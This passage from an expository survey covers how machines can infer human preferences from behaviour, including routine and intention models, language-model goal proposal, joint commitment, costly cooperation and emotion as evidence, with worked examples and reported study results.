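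However, the machine can add up the sequences without listing them. In Cundy and Filan's model, a person's next choice depends only on their current state. For each point in the trip, the machine can therefore store the total probability of all the sequences that reach it, and use those totals to calculate the next one. For 20 moves, it considers only the 210 stretches between one point and a later one. *Multi-Level Discovery of Deep Options* (2017) uses a similar calculation to learn people's routines, but not their preferences, from recordings of them performing surgical tasks. Of the boundaries it found between routines, 72 per cent had exactly one human-marked boundary within a 300-millisecond window.

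Planning is the harder problem, because the machine has to recalculate the value of every option for each reward function and each set of routines. Even if every routine leads to just one cell of the taxi grid, there are 2²⁵, or about 34 million, possible sets. Routines made of other routines, as in the essay example, would add many more.

Some methods reduce this computation by assuming that a person has only a few goals and switches between them. *Hierarchical Task Decomposition for Execution Monitoring and Error Recovery* (2025) summarises earlier work that divides a demonstration into segments and infers a reward function for each. *Probabilistic Recurrent Intention Switching Model* (Sheng, Zhu and Boedecker, 2026) uses a small neural network that stores information about earlier moves and estimates which of K intentions the person has at each step. This takes about n × K calculations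 for n moves, compared with n × K² for methods that track the chance of switching from each intention to every other. For 500 moves, this makes little difference with three intentions (1,500 calculations instead of 4,500), but with 150 intentions it would take 75,000 calculations instead of more than 11 million.

The network's memory also helps when the reason for switching builds up over time. Sheng and colleagues simulated an agent that became more likely to give up each time it hit a barrier, and their method tracked its growing frustration. They also applied the method to recordings of ten thirsty mice in a dark labyrinth, and it distinguished between seeking water, returning home and exploring. It predicted the mice's moves better than an earlier method that considered only a fixed number of past steps.

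When Sheng and colleagues applied the method to recordings of people operating a robot arm, it found four intentions: approaching or leaving an object, grasping it, carrying it and idling. Each intention has its own reward function, but these functions describe steps in a task, not what the operator ultimately wants. A machine that treated them as preferences would wrongly conclude that people value closing the gripper for its own sake. Cundy and Filan's model avoids this mistake because it has one reward function for the whole trip and treats routines only as ways of earning reward.

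It is also hard to tell how many intentions to include. In the robot recordings, predictions kept improving up to six intentions, the most the researchers tried, but the fifth and sixth described only brief adjustments of the gripper. The method also needs a complete recording, so an assistant couldn't use it partway through a task.

### Using language models to propose goals

A machine can also save computation by considering only plausible goals. In the experiment in *Infinite Ends from Finite Samples*, people again guessed which word someone was spelling with lettered blocks, but this time from between 145 and 807 possible words instead of five. The model suggests ways to complete the partial words already stacked, much like autocomplete on a phone, and checks whether each suggestion fits the person's moves. If the blocks spell "ink", it may suggest "pink", but it drops that suggestion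 when the person puts a T on top of the P. The model was about as accurate as one that tested every word, and it matched people's guesses best when it kept only two possibilities at a time.

No dictionary lists everyday goals, so several researchers now use language models to suggest them. In *Towards Machine Theory of Mind with Large Language Model-Augmented Inverse Planning*, Gelpí, Xue and Cunningham (2025) had GPT-4o propose 20 hypotheses about a person's taste in restaurants and estimate how likely each possible move would be under each hypothesis, then applied Bayes' rule. In one test, the person walks towards a Japanese restaurant, sees that it is closed and goes back to a Chinese one. The method gave a probability of 48.4 per cent to the hypothesis that they like Japanese food best and Chinese food second. GPT-4o gave that hypothesis only 1.2 per cent when it judged the hypotheses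 directly.

The method can also allow for choices that people had little control over. Gelpí and colleagues simulated a woman called Alice who likes Thai and Indian food but eats Thai food at only one of four meals. At the others, she is ill or her favourite foods aren't available. The method gave a combined probability of 37 per cent to the two hypotheses that matched her real tastes. The language model's direct judgement gave them 5 per cent and mostly favoured plain or comfort food. On separate questions about the goals of people searching for things in an apartment, the method got 67.5 per cent right, while humans got 74 per cent.

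Other methods give the language model a larger role. *Hypothesis-Driven Theory-of-Mind Reasoning for Large Language Models* (2025) describes a method that writes its hypotheses in ordinary language and updates their weights after each action. Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *AutoToM*, also have the language model choose which beliefs and goals to include in the model of the person. Their program adds a belief or goal if the gain in certainty about the answer justifies the extra complexity. But as the smoker example showed, a more certain answer isn't necessarily more accurate.

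Language models can also replace the planning calculation. In *Structured LLM Reasoning for Zero-Shot Human–Robot Coordination Under Hidden Goals* (2026), a robot and a person build something together, but the robot doesn't know exactly what the person is trying to build. For each possible goal, a language model predicts what the person would do, and the robot compares this with what they did, so it doesn't have to calculate the best plan for each goal.

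This lets the modeller consider many more goals, but it also makes the human model harder to inspect. In Cundy and Filan's method, the modeller writes down the driver's possible routines, so anyone can check them. A language model may already have learned that people often drive past work on their way to the shops, but its assumptions about how people behave are not written down anywhere. Gelpí and colleagues also warn that the language model may produce stereotyped hypotheses.

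Language models also differ in how well they use evidence. *Zero-Shot Goal Recognition with Large Language Models* (Gusmão, Oren and colleagues, 2026) gave four models a list of possible goals and some of the actions in a plan, and compared their results with a method based on landmarks, which are actions that anyone pursuing a given goal must take. The landmark method favours the goal with the largest share of its landmarks among the observed actions. The table shows how often the true goal was among those ranked highest by the landmark method and by three of the language models.

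| Method | With 10% of the actions | With all the actions |
|---|---|---|
| Landmarks | 44.8% | 98.8% |
| GPT-4o | 44.3% | 44.8% |
| GPT-5.4 | 47.3% | 78.5% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 67.3% | 96.9% |

GPT-OSS-20B's early lead is partly an artefact, because given 10 per cent of the actions it tied almost five goals for first place on average. But given all the actions it did nearly as well as the landmark method, while GPT-4o hardly improved. Gelpí and colleagues also used GPT-4o in their restaurant test, where it did much better when they used Bayes' rule to combine the evidence.

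Explicit planning models also remain useful for understanding physical movement. *A computational framework for understanding embodied plans* (Shah, Saeed and colleagues, 2026) models how people build with blocks at three levels: steps such as picking up a block, the movements of the body, and the physics of falling objects. The probability of a plan falls exponentially with the energy it takes. The model matched people's judgements about a builder's goals and actions better than ChatGPT did. However, it always treats plans that take less energy as more likely. If a builder used a familiar but roundabout method, the model could make the same mistake as the flat learner, which inferred that the driver enjoyed the detour.

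## Interpreting actions taken under joint commitments

When people do things together, their actions depend on what they owe each other as well as on what they want. Suppose Ana and Ben are preparing a presentation, and Ana stays late to work on it eight evenings out of ten. Under the plain Boltzmann model with β = 1, odds of four to one imply that staying is worth ln 4 ≈ 1.4 more to her than going home. An assistant using this model might sign her up for more presentations, but she may be staying only because she told Ben she would.

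A human model that allows for this could add up four reasons:

value of staying − value of leaving = own desire + care for Ben + obligation + reputation

Ana's own desire is how much more she wants the finished presentation than a free evening, and it can be negative. Own desire, obligation, care and reputation must add up to 1.4. If obligation contributes 2, and care and reputation contribute nothing, her own desire is −0.6, which means she would rather have the evening free.

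People can feel committed without having agreed to anything. Michael (2022), in *The Philosophy and Psychology of Commitment*, describes two colleagues, Polly and Pam, who smoke together on a balcony every afternoon. They never arranged this, but Polly feels committed to showing up because she knows Pam expects her. A machine that inferred Polly's preferences by counting her afternoon cigarettes would overestimate how much she likes smoking.

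### Telling the reasons apart

Each reason predicts a different response when circumstances change. The table shows what Ana would tend to do if each reason were her only one for staying.

| What changes | Wants the presentation finished | Cares about Ben | Feels obliged to Ben | Wants to look reliable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ben says she can go, but he will have to finish alone | Stays | Stays | Leaves | Depends on whether she thinks he means it |
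| She hears that Ben no longer needs the presentation | Stays | Leaves | Checks with Ben first | Checks with Ben first |
| Nobody will know whether she stayed | Stays | Stays | Stays | Leaves |
| A colleague offers to do her share equally well | Leaves | Leaves | Checks with Ben first | Checks with Ben first |

Most people have several of these reasons at once, so a machine would have to compare how often Ana stays in each situation. Suppose she stays on only five evenings in ten when Ben is travelling and can't find out. The odds are now even, so the terms add up to zero. If nothing else has changed, reputation accounted for the whole 1.4. But something else may well have changed, since working late could also be less pleasant without Ben.

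### Gilbert and Bratman on acting together

Margaret Gilbert thinks obligation is part of acting together, while other philosophers think it only often accompanies acting together. In her 2009 definition, people share an intention to do A if they are "jointly committed to intend as a body to do A", which means acting as far as possible like a single agent with that intention. They create the commitment by openly expressing their readiness to each other, so that everyone knows everyone is ready.

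On Gilbert's account, each person in a joint commitment can demand that the others do their part, and can rebuke them if they don't. Unless they have agreed otherwise, nobody can change or cancel the plan alone. The commitment can outlast everyone's wish to keep it. In her example, two people set out to walk to the top of a hill. Halfway up, both are tired and neither still intends to reach the top, but neither has said so. Gilbert thinks they still share the intention to reach it.

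Michael Bratman explains shared intention in terms of the individual intentions in his theory of planning. Each person intends that they do the activity together, partly through the other's intention, and each adjusts their plans to fit the other's. Bratman agrees that people who act together usually have obligations to each other. But he thinks these are ordinary moral obligations that come from promises, assurances and reliance, and he is not convinced that acting together requires them. Gilbert thinks the obligations of a joint commitment are a separate, social kind that neither morality nor individual rationality explains.

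On Gilbert's account, a model of human behaviour needs an obligation term whenever people share an intention, and the commitment belongs to the pair. One walker can reconsider alone, as in the earlier model of individual intentions, but the commitment remains until both agree to end it. The two tired walkers' continued climbing is therefore no evidence that either wants to reach the top. Levesque and colleagues built a similar rule into their logic of teamwork, in which a member who privately concludes that the team's goal is impossible must try to tell the others. Checking with a partner before stopping is therefore a useful sign of joint commitment.

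On Bratman's account, the modeller would add an obligation term only if there is evidence of a promise, an assurance or reliance. The tired walkers have lost the individual intentions that made up their shared intention, so a machine would need another explanation for why they keep going. Perhaps each wrongly believes that the other wants to continue. On either account, an assistant could help by telling each walker that the other is tired.

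Polly's case fits poorly into a model in which an obligation is either present or absent. Michael argues that some social commitments involve no obligation, and he distinguishes what people owe from how committed they feel. To predict behaviour, a modeller mainly needs to know how committed people feel, which can vary in strength. Whether a machine should count a felt obligation as one of the person's preferences is a separate question.

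### Planning as one agent

Kleiman-Weiner, Ho and colleagues (2016), in *Coordinate to cooperate or compete*, turned joint intention into a planning method. Each player imagines a group agent that controls both players, works out what it would do, and then carries out their own part. The group agent maximises

w × (player 1's points) + (1 − w) × (player 2's points)

where w is the weight that the group gives to player 1. It chooses pairs of actions by the Boltzmann rule, with β = 4. To find the probability of one player's action, the model adds up the probabilities of every pair that includes it.

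The researchers tested this in four grid games. Players earned 10 points for reaching their goal and lost 1 for each attempted move. The round ended as soon as anyone reached their goal, so both players could score only if they arrived on the same turn. In one game, one player had to take a longer route around the other. That player would earn 7 points, and the one who waited would earn 9.

With w = 0.5, the group agent is indifferent to who waits, because both plans are worth 8. With w = 0.6, the plan in which player 1 waits is worth 0.6 × 9 + 0.4 × 7 = 8.2, and the other plan is worth 7.8. If we treat this as a single choice and ignore discounting, player 1 waits with probability 0.83. After each round, the players infer w from what happened, so a player who has given way once is more likely to do so again. A flat learner that saw player 2 take the long route round after round might conclude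 that player 2 likes walking, whereas in the group model the players have settled into a convention.

The model also includes a competitive mode, in which each player maximises their own points and assumes that the other is heading straight for their own goal. Players infer their partner's mode and adopt it themselves. When both reach their goals in a social dilemma, where each does better by competing whatever the other does, only cooperation explains their success. Joint success is weaker evidence of cooperation in a game where both players gain by coordinating, because it might be luck.

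About 50 pairs of people played each game for 30 rounds. The correlation between how often each pair cooperated and what the model predicted was at least 0.96 in every game. In the two social dilemmas, models with only one of the modes reached at most 0.45. However, the full model predicted each round after seeing that pair's earlier rounds, which makes pairs with settled habits easy to predict. The researchers also told the players each other's goals, so the games don't show whether the method can infer joint plans and unknown preferences together. Shum, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2019) studied the related problem of inferring who is cooperating with whom from a few observed actions.

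Some actions make sense only as part of a joint plan. Suppose a cook carries a tomato to a counter, puts it down and walks away. A flat learner would treat this as an error, or infer that the cook likes leaving tomatoes on counters, unless it knew that a second cook on the other side needed the tomato for a salad. In *Too Many Cooks* by Wang, Wu and colleagues (2020), simulated cooks infer from one another's movements who is doing which part of a recipe. They also consider that two cooks may be sharing one part, which lets them complete steps that neither could finish alone. The full system did better than versions that lacked one or more of its abilities.

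### Settling on the same goal

A group that wants to cooperate still has to pick one goal and stick to it. *Modeling Communication to Coordinate Perspectives in Cooperation* (2021) follows Gilbert in requiring commitment as a collective body, and represents the group as a mind with its own beliefs, desires and intentions:

P(mind of We) = P(beliefs) × P(desires) × P(intentions given those beliefs and desires)

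The model is called Imagined We because the shared mind exists only in each person's imagination. Each person has their own version and uses the others' actions to keep the versions aligned.

Suppose you are hunting with two others, and the group can chase either of two equally good animals, A and B. Each of the others makes a first move that is twice as likely if the group is after A as if it is after B. If both targets seemed equally likely at first, the odds are now four to one in favour of A, so you join the chase. Your move makes the others more confident that the group is after A. A machine that watched only you would infer that you prefer A, although you would have chased B just as willingly.

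Tang, Gong and colleagues (2022) used a hunting game to study joint commitment in people in *Exploring an Imagined "We" in Human Collective Hunting*. *Joint Commitment in Human Cooperative Hunting through an "Imagined We"* later compared the Imagined We model with people and with simulated hunters that learned to cooperate by sharing rewards. Teams of people and teams of Imagined We hunters kept their performance high, but the reward-sharing teams didn't. Their failure suggests that caring about a partner's reward is not enough to keep a team on one target. It may also reflect the learning method, since the hunters had to discover cooperation by trial and error.

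### Choosing to act together at a cost

In all these models, people act together to achieve something else, but people might also value acting together for its own sake. *Crazy for you! Understanding Utility in Joint Actions* (Curioni, Voinov and colleagues, 2020) tested this with 20 pairs of adults at a large touchscreen. One person in each pair, the decision-maker, earned points by tapping boxes to clear them. In half the trials, they could choose to work alone or with their partner. Working together halved the boxes the decision-maker cleared and the points they earned, and it required the two people to tap matching boxes within 300 milliseconds of each other.

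Choosing to work together would therefore have made sense only if it were at least twice as fast, but it was slower. Decision-makers earned an average of 8 points in 1.6 seconds alone and 4 points in 1.9 seconds together, yet they chose to work together 76 per cent of the time. In a control experiment, 20 people working alone chose between tapping with one hand and tapping matching boxes with both hands. They chose two hands only 28 per cent of the time, so people don't seem to enjoy synchronised tapping for its own sake. In a third experiment, the researchers stressed the importance of the score, and people still worked together in 74 per cent of the trials where they had a choice.

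The pattern held in two further experiments in *Human adults prefer to cooperate even when it is costly* (Curioni, Voinov and colleagues, 2022). Decision-makers chose to work together 86 per cent of the time, although each tap took nearly twice as long. People working alone chose to use two hands 35 per cent of the time. The researchers propose that the utility of acting together should include a reward for doing so and a cost of coordinating. But in the first three experiments, participants' pay didn't depend on their scores, so they lost no money by giving up points.

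The partners also stood side by side, and Curioni and colleagues acknowledge that decision-makers may have been protecting their reputations. In *Preferences for costly cooperation are highly individualized*, Lalli, Carter and colleagues repeated the task with 50 pairs seated farther apart and out of each other's view. The preference for working together disappeared. People chose to work alone slightly more often, but the difference could have been due to chance. When asked why, some people mentioned efficiency and others the social value of cooperating.

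*Preferences for costly cooperation are shaped by social pressure* reports a further experiment, in which 25 pairs used separate devices but both people could see whether each trial was forced or chosen. The helper therefore knew when the decision-maker had chosen to include them, and the preference for working together returned. A machine that had seen only the first experiment would probably have overestimated how much people enjoy working together. These results don't show that reputation was the only reason, since decision-makers may also have included their partner out of kindness, to spare them from knowing they had been left out.

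### How relationships change the evidence

What an action reveals about desire also depends on how close the people are. Friends may share a burrito without thinking about it, while two people who have just met would probably need to be very hungry to bite from the same one. Chen, Thomas and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse planning of social interactions in relationships*, add this discomfort to the value of an action:

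value = (desire × how fully the action satisfies it) − effort − discomfort

discomfort = risk × (1 − I)^γ

Risk is how much the action exposes people to each other, for example through saliva. I is how intimate the relationship is, from 0 to 1, and γ controls how quickly intimacy reduces discomfort. The researchers use the data to estimate weights for the satisfied desire, the effort and the discomfort. The model treats the two people as a single agent that has shared desires and chooses by the Boltzmann rule.

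Suppose the weights are 6 for desire and 4 for discomfort, γ = 1, and the pair can either bite from the same burrito or walk away. Let intimacy be 0.1 for coworkers and 0.9 for close friends, and let desire be either weak (0.2) or strong (0.8).

| | Chance of sharing if desire is weak | Chance of sharing if desire is strong | Sharing multiplies the odds of strong desire by | Walking away multiplies the odds of weak desire by |
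|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coworkers | 0.08 | 0.77 | 9 | 4 |
| Close friends | 0.69 | 0.99 | 1.4 | 26 |

Sharing is therefore much stronger evidence of desire in the formal relationship, and declining to share is stronger evidence of indifference in the close one.

Chen and colleagues tested whether people reason this way in six experiments with 1,554 adults in the United States. In the first two, participants read 16 stories about pairs who could share food. Each pair either walked away, made an effort to share hygienically (for example by fetching a knife), or took bites from the same food. Before and after learning what each pair did, participants rated how much the pair wanted the food. As the model predicts, sharing raised the ratings more when the relationship was formal, and declining lowered them more when it was intimate. When the story didn't mention whether a knife was nearby, participants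 who read that a formal pair had shared bites were also more inclined to infer that there was no knife.

In two more experiments, participants learned from the stories how much the pair wanted the food, then judged their relationship. They took biting from the same burrito as a sign of intimacy, but a weaker one if the pair were very hungry or a knife was hard to get. The last two experiments replaced food with other kinds of exposure, such as sharing a sleeping bag or comparing salaries, and found similar patterns.

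To specify the options that the Boltzmann formula needs for ordinary stories, the researchers had a language model suggest what else each pair might have done, usually two to four alternatives. The language model also rated every action for effort, risk and how well it met the pair's goal. The full model's predictions correlated with participants' average judgements at about 0.99 in all three pairs of experiments. A version without discomfort predicted almost the same inferences about desire for every relationship.

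Those correlations are between averages, which leave out most of the variation between people. In the first experiment, adding discomfort improved the log-likelihood of a participant's 16 judgements by only 0.08, so it hardly helped predict any one person's answers. In two of the other experiments, the improvement was indistinguishable from zero under the preregistered model and became clear only after the researchers changed how the model weighted the alternatives.

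The experiments also measured what observers infer about invented characters, so they can't show whether coworkers who share a burrito want it more than friends who do. Because the model gives each pair one set of desires, it can't represent someone who goes along reluctantly. If Alice takes a bite only because Bob insists, the model assigns both the same desire for the burrito.

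## Modelling emotion as an influence on choice and as evidence of preference

Emotional reactions can be evidence of how an outcome compares with what someone wanted. If Alice grimaces as she takes the bite that Bob insisted on, her face shows a reluctance that an observer couldn't infer from the bite alone. But emotion also changes what people do, as when someone sends an insulting email in anger and apologises the next morning.

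### Visceral factors

Loewenstein (1996), in *Out of Control*, uses the term "visceral factors" for hunger, pain, sexual desire, drug cravings, and emotions such as anger and fear. These states feel good or, more often, bad in themselves, and they change how much particular things seem worth at that moment. Hunger makes food more attractive, and anger does the same for aggression. Visceral factors rise and fall with circumstances, whereas tastes change slowly through experience. For example, hunger can lead someone to buy three sandwiches just before lunch without changing their lasting taste for sandwiches.

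Loewenstein therefore writes the value of a meal as v(x, a, t), where x is the meal, a is how hungry the person is when they eat it, and t is the delay. A standard reward function leaves out a, so the extra sandwiches have to be modelled as taste or random error.

How a feeling affects choice depends on its intensity. Someone who is slightly sleepy might sensibly leave work early. Someone who knows they will be very sleepy in the morning may put the alarm clock across the room, because they expect to act against their plan to get up. At the extreme, people fall asleep at the wheel without choosing to, so there is no decision to model.

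### Hot-cold empathy gaps

People who are calm tend to underestimate how much a visceral factor will affect them. Psychologists call this a hot-cold empathy gap. Loewenstein describes a study by Christensen-Szalanski, who asked pregnant women whether they wanted anaesthesia during childbirth. Most said no, but most changed their minds after labour began and they felt the pain. Women who had given birth before changed their minds too.

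Christensen-Szalanski explained the reversals by hyperbolic discounting. Loewenstein objects that this would have made some women change their minds shortly before labour, as the pain came near, but none did. He also cites Walter Mischel's experiments, in which children could have a better treat if they waited for it. The children found it harder to wait when either treat was in front of them, even the better one, but easier when they were shown a photograph of the treats. A discount curve depends only on the delay, so it can't explain these differences.

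The gap also works in the other direction, so people in a hot state expect the state to matter later when it won't. In a 1998 experiment, Daniel Read and Barbara van Leeuwen asked office workers to choose a snack to receive a week later. The table shows how many chose an unhealthy one.

| | Hungry when choosing | Not hungry when choosing |
|---|---|---|
| Likely to be hungry at delivery | 78% | 56% |
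| Unlikely to be hungry at delivery | 42% | 26% |

It makes sense to plan for the hunger expected next week. Today's hunger will be gone by then, yet it raised the share of unhealthy choices by 22 and 16 percentage points. With β = 1, a machine that ignored current hunger would infer that unhealthy snacks were worth 0.7 to 1.0 more to the hungry workers than to the others.

The women's refusal of anaesthesia and their later request for it are both evidence of what they wanted. They may have underestimated the pain when they refused, or the pain may have kept them from considering reasons they still cared about when they later asked for it. Whether an assistant should act on the calm preference or the agitated one is a separate question about which departures from rationality it should correct.

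### Three ways that anger could change a choice

A modeller can represent emotion as a hidden state that changes some part of the Boltzmann formula. To see which part, suppose Omar gets a rude email from a colleague. An insulting reply would give him satisfaction worth 1 now and do damage worth 4 to their working relationship in a month's time. When he is calm he counts both in full, so the reply is worth 1 − 4 = −3 compared with saying nothing. With β = 1, he sends it 5 per cent of the time. When he is angry, he sends it half the time. Any of these changes would be enough to explain that:

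- Anger changes the weights, so that the satisfaction of hurting his colleague counts for 4 instead of 1.
- Anger changes the discount rate, so that anything a month away counts for only a quarter as much.
- Anger lowers β to 0, so that he chooses at random.

Omar's emails can't show which explanation is right, but other choices that he makes while angry could. The table gives the probability of each.

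| Choice | Calm | Angry, new weights | Angry, new discount rate | Angry, β = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Send the insulting reply | 0.05 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Wait a month for a payment worth 4 instead of taking one worth 2 now | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.27 | 0.50 |
| Pay 3 more than necessary for the same item | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.50 |

If Omar turns down the later payment but still shops sensibly, anger has probably made him impatient. If he chooses badly in both cases, it has probably made him erratic. If he sent the reply more than half the time, a lower β alone couldn't explain it, because random error never makes the worse of two options more likely than the better one.

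Loewenstein expects a visceral factor such as hunger to have a narrow effect. A hungry person makes short-sighted choices between food now and food later, but would probably choose normally between money now and money later, and might also choose normally between food tomorrow and food the day after. If so, hunger adds weight only to food that is available immediately, rather than changing the discount rate in general, and a modeller can write that into the formula. These are conjectures, and real anger may have several of these effects at once.

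A hot state can reverse the effect of a temptation. *The Push and Pull of Temptation* reports three studies of people who were experiencing drives such as craving and sexual arousal (a hot state) or weren't (a cold state). Temptation led people in a cold state to think in ways that supported self-control, but in a hot state the same mental processes supported giving in. The fixed temptation term of 3 in the smoker example can't represent someone who becomes less likely to smoke on seeing a cigarette one day and more likely to on another.

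### Inferring the hidden state

The machine usually can't observe whether Omar is angry, so it has to add up the possibilities:

P(action) = P(calm) × P(action | calm) + P(angry) × P(action | angry)

If he is angry on one occasion in ten, he sends an insult about 9 per cent of the time. The plain Boltzmann model would infer that he prefers holding back by 2.3, but his true preference when calm is 3. If he is angry half the time, the inferred preference falls to about 1, although his calm preference hasn't changed. The formula can also be used to infer anger from behaviour. One insulting reply raises the probability that he was angry from 10 to 54 per cent, and a machine that had seen the colleague's rude email could be more confident still.

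Anger fades, so the model also needs a rule for how emotional states change. In *Human Emotion Verification by Action Languages via Answer Set Programming*, Brännström and Nieves (2026) point out that many interactive systems rely on snapshots of a user's past behaviour, which can go out of date within a single conversation. They instead describe an emotion as a combination of factors, such as whether an event fits the person's goals, who is accountable for it, and how much control the person has. They write explicit rules for how actions change these factors. A program can then check in advance whether a sequence of its own actions would put the user into a state the rules forbid.

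### Emotion as a way of setting priorities

Loewenstein doesn't regard visceral factors as mere interference. Hunger makes people eat, and children who can't feel pain need constant watching. Shifting weights can serve a steady goal, and Liu, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Emotional Preferences as Goal-Priority Regulation*, built artificial agents that work this way. Their agent lives on a three-by-three grid with a fruit tree, which provides achievement, and a box of batteries, which provides energy. Each action uses up a unit of energy. The agent picks the action with the highest value of

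w₁ × expected achievement + w₂ × expected energy

where a separate network sets the weights w₁ and w₂ afresh in each situation. The researchers trained this network only to keep the agent alive for as long as possible.

The network learned to favour energy at first and often switched to achievement later. The batteries had already run out in 93 per cent of the situations in which it put nearly all the weight on achievement. The agent survived for an average of 15.0 steps, compared with 12.9 for the best fixed weights and 14.5 for a handwritten rule that switched when no batteries were left. An agent trained directly to survive, without the two sub-goals, lasted 16.0 steps.

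An observer who saw only this agent's early moves would infer that it cares about batteries, and one who saw only its late moves might infer that it cares about fruit. The network's training rewarded neither for its own sake. If human emotions work similarly, a machine should look for the longer-term goal behind the changing weights. However, Liu and colleagues say they are not offering a complete model of human emotion, and people's emotions are often stronger than is useful. Loewenstein notes, for example, that extreme fear tends to cause panic or paralysis instead of escape.

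### Working backwards from a reaction

According to appraisal theories, emotions arise from how a person evaluates an event against their goals and expectations. Ong, Zaki and Goodman (2018), in *Computational Models of Emotion Inference in Theory of Mind*, describe how people use a similar theory to understand one another. They expect an outcome, together with someone's beliefs and desires, to cause an emotion, which then causes expressions and further actions. An observer who knows the outcome and the emotion can use Bayes' rule to work back to the beliefs and desires:

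P(beliefs, desires | emotion, outcome) ∝ P(emotion | outcome, beliefs, desires) × P(beliefs, desires)

The last term includes anything the observer has already learned, for example from what the person chose.

Suppose Priya orders dish A from a menu in a language she barely reads. The machine initially assigns equal probability to her wanting A or B. Because she may misread the menu, she orders A with probability 0.7 if she wants A and 0.3 if she wants B. When A arrives, she looks disappointed.

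| | Orders A | Looks disappointed at getting A | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wants A | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.07 |
| Wants B | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.18 |

The probability that she wanted B is now 0.18 / 0.25 = 0.72, although she chose A. If she hadn't looked disappointed, the probability that she wanted A would have risen from 0.70 to 0.84.

Another explanation is that Priya wanted A but the kitchen cooked it badly. Suppose this happens to one dish in five, and a badly cooked dish has a 0.6 probability of disappointing even someone who wanted A. The 0.1 in the table then becomes 0.2, and the probability that she wanted B falls to 0.56. To interpret her reaction, the machine needs to know what she expected as well as what she wanted.

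### Reading beliefs and desires from faces

Wu, Baker and colleagues (2018), in *Rational Inference of Beliefs and Desires From Emotional Expressions*, tested whether people can infer both what someone believes and what they want from their emotional expressions. Their opening example is the 2014 World Cup final, in which Germany beat Argentina. A fan's expression at the winning goal depended on which team they supported and how likely they had thought the goal was.

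In two of the four experiments, participants judged someone who only watched an event, and in the other two they judged someone who caused it. Participants saw either the person's reaction to the outcome alone or both that reaction and her earlier reaction to what she expected. The earlier reaction helps because a fan who looks upset after a goal may or may not have expected it, but if she looked hopeful beforehand, she probably expected something else.

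Participants could tell what the person wanted in all four experiments. When she was only watching, their ability to tell what she believed depended on whether they saw one reaction or both. When she had caused the event by an action that made little sense given her beliefs and desires, they couldn't infer her beliefs even from both reactions. A Bayesian model made the same inferences and the same mistakes, with correlations of at least 0.95. *Inferring Beliefs and Desires From Emotional Reactions to Anticipated and Observed Events* (Wu and Schulz, 2017) found a similar difference in 122 children with an average age of five. When a character's expression stayed positive or negative throughout, they could tell what the character wanted but not consistently what it believed.

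So facial expressions seem to be better evidence of desire than of belief. That would limit their use in a case like Beth's detour, where an observer has to decide whether she was avoiding donuts or didn't know that the noodle shop was closed.

### Guilt and envy on a game show

A happy or sad face reveals little about why an outcome pleased or upset someone. Houlihan, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2023), in *Emotion prediction as computation over a generative theory of mind*, modelled 20 finer-grained emotions, including guilt, envy and relief, using the British game show *Golden Balls*. Two players promise to share a pot of money, then secretly choose to split or steal. If both split, each gets half. If only one steals, that player takes everything, and if both steal, neither gets any. Stealing never earns a player less than splitting would, yet about half of players split.

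The model predicts a player's emotions in three steps:

1. From the player's choice, it infers how much they care about money, about not getting more than the other player, about not getting less, and about what the audience will think of them. It also infers how likely they thought the other player was to split.
2. It computes appraisals from these values and beliefs: how good the outcome was for the player, how it compared with what they expected, and how it would have differed if either player had chosen otherwise.
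3. It converts the appraisals into emotions, using links that it learned from the judgements of 554 observers.

Houlihan and colleagues tested the model against the predictions of another 1,512 observers, who read about 20 players with different jobs. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, the model scored 0.85. A version that didn't update its assumptions about players after their choices scored 0.76, and one in which players cared only about money scored 0.66. The simpler versions did much worse at predicting how one player's feelings would differ from the average player's, scoring 0.09 and 0.12 compared with the full model's 0.44.

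The money-only version failed partly because observers didn't expect joy to depend only on winnings. For a given pot, they expected players who split it to be about as happy as players who stole all of it, but less guilty. If they are right, guilt is evidence about motives that the choice alone doesn't reveal, since one player may steal out of greed and another for fear of being left with nothing. A player who looks guilty after stealing everything probably cares about fairness, although the theft alone suggests otherwise.

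But the experiment measured only what observers expected players to feel. The researchers deliberately didn't test whether these expectations were right, and they note that people make systematic errors about one another's emotions.

### Learning a task from facial reactions

EMPATHIC, a framework that Yuchen Cui and colleagues published in 2020, uses real facial reactions to teach a machine. A camera recorded people's faces as they watched a simulated taxi collect passengers and run into obstacles. A neural network learned from these recordings to estimate how good or bad each event was. It could then rank the types of event by reward, and live reactions helped the taxi improve its driving. The network could also help judge how well a robot arm performed a different task.

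The viewers gave this feedback without pressing a button or saying anything. However, the researchers had set the taxi game's rewards themselves, so they could train the network on reactions to events whose value they knew. With a household robot, the correct values aren't known in advance, and a person watching it may be frowning at something unrelated, such as a message on their phone.

### What language models can infer

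Much of what a digital assistant learns about its users' feelings comes from text. In *Human-like Affective Cognition in Foundation Models* (2024), Gandhi, Lynch and colleagues tested whether language models can reason about goals, outcomes and emotions in short stories. In one story, Amy is applying to a local state college and a private one. If she gets into the private college and is disappointed, she presumably wanted the state college. The researchers turned 20 stories into 1,280 questions by varying the details and which fact was left out. Some questions also included a picture of the character's face.

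They had 567 people answer the questions, then counted how often each model chose the most common human answer. For questions without pictures, the table compares some of these results with how often an individual person chose the answer that most others gave.

| What to infer | Individual person | Language model | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether the outcome fitted the character's goal | 86% | 89% (GPT-4) | 50% |
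| The character's emotion | 64% | 62% (Claude 3.5) | 25% |
| The outcome, in stories about safety and surprise | 76% | 89% (Claude 3.5) | 50% |
| Whether the character felt safe | 70% | 61% (Claude 3.5) | 50% |

Asking GPT-4 to reason step by step raised its score on goals from 71 to 89 per cent. Adding pictures of faces sometimes lowered scores. In stories about goals and control, it reduced Claude 3.5's score on outcomes from 87 to 73 per cent.

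A score above the human one doesn't mean that the model understands emotions better than people do, because the correct answer is whatever most people said. Someone who disagrees with the majority about Amy may have a different but reasonable view of her. In the stories about safety and surprise, the emotions the researchers assigned from appraisal theory matched people's answers only 41 per cent of the time, while people matched one another 69 per cent of the time. A modeller who copies the links between appraisals and emotions from a textbook may therefore misread ordinary people.

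In 2025, Katja Schlegel and colleagues gave six language models five standard tests of emotional intelligence. The models averaged 81 per cent and people averaged 56 per cent. Current models would probably do better, because they are stronger and usually reason before they answer, which helped a great deal in the 2024 study. But these tests describe the situation fully and have agreed answers. An assistant that reads "fine, whatever" from a user has to work out what happened, what the user hoped for, and whether they mean it.

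### Managed and misread expressions

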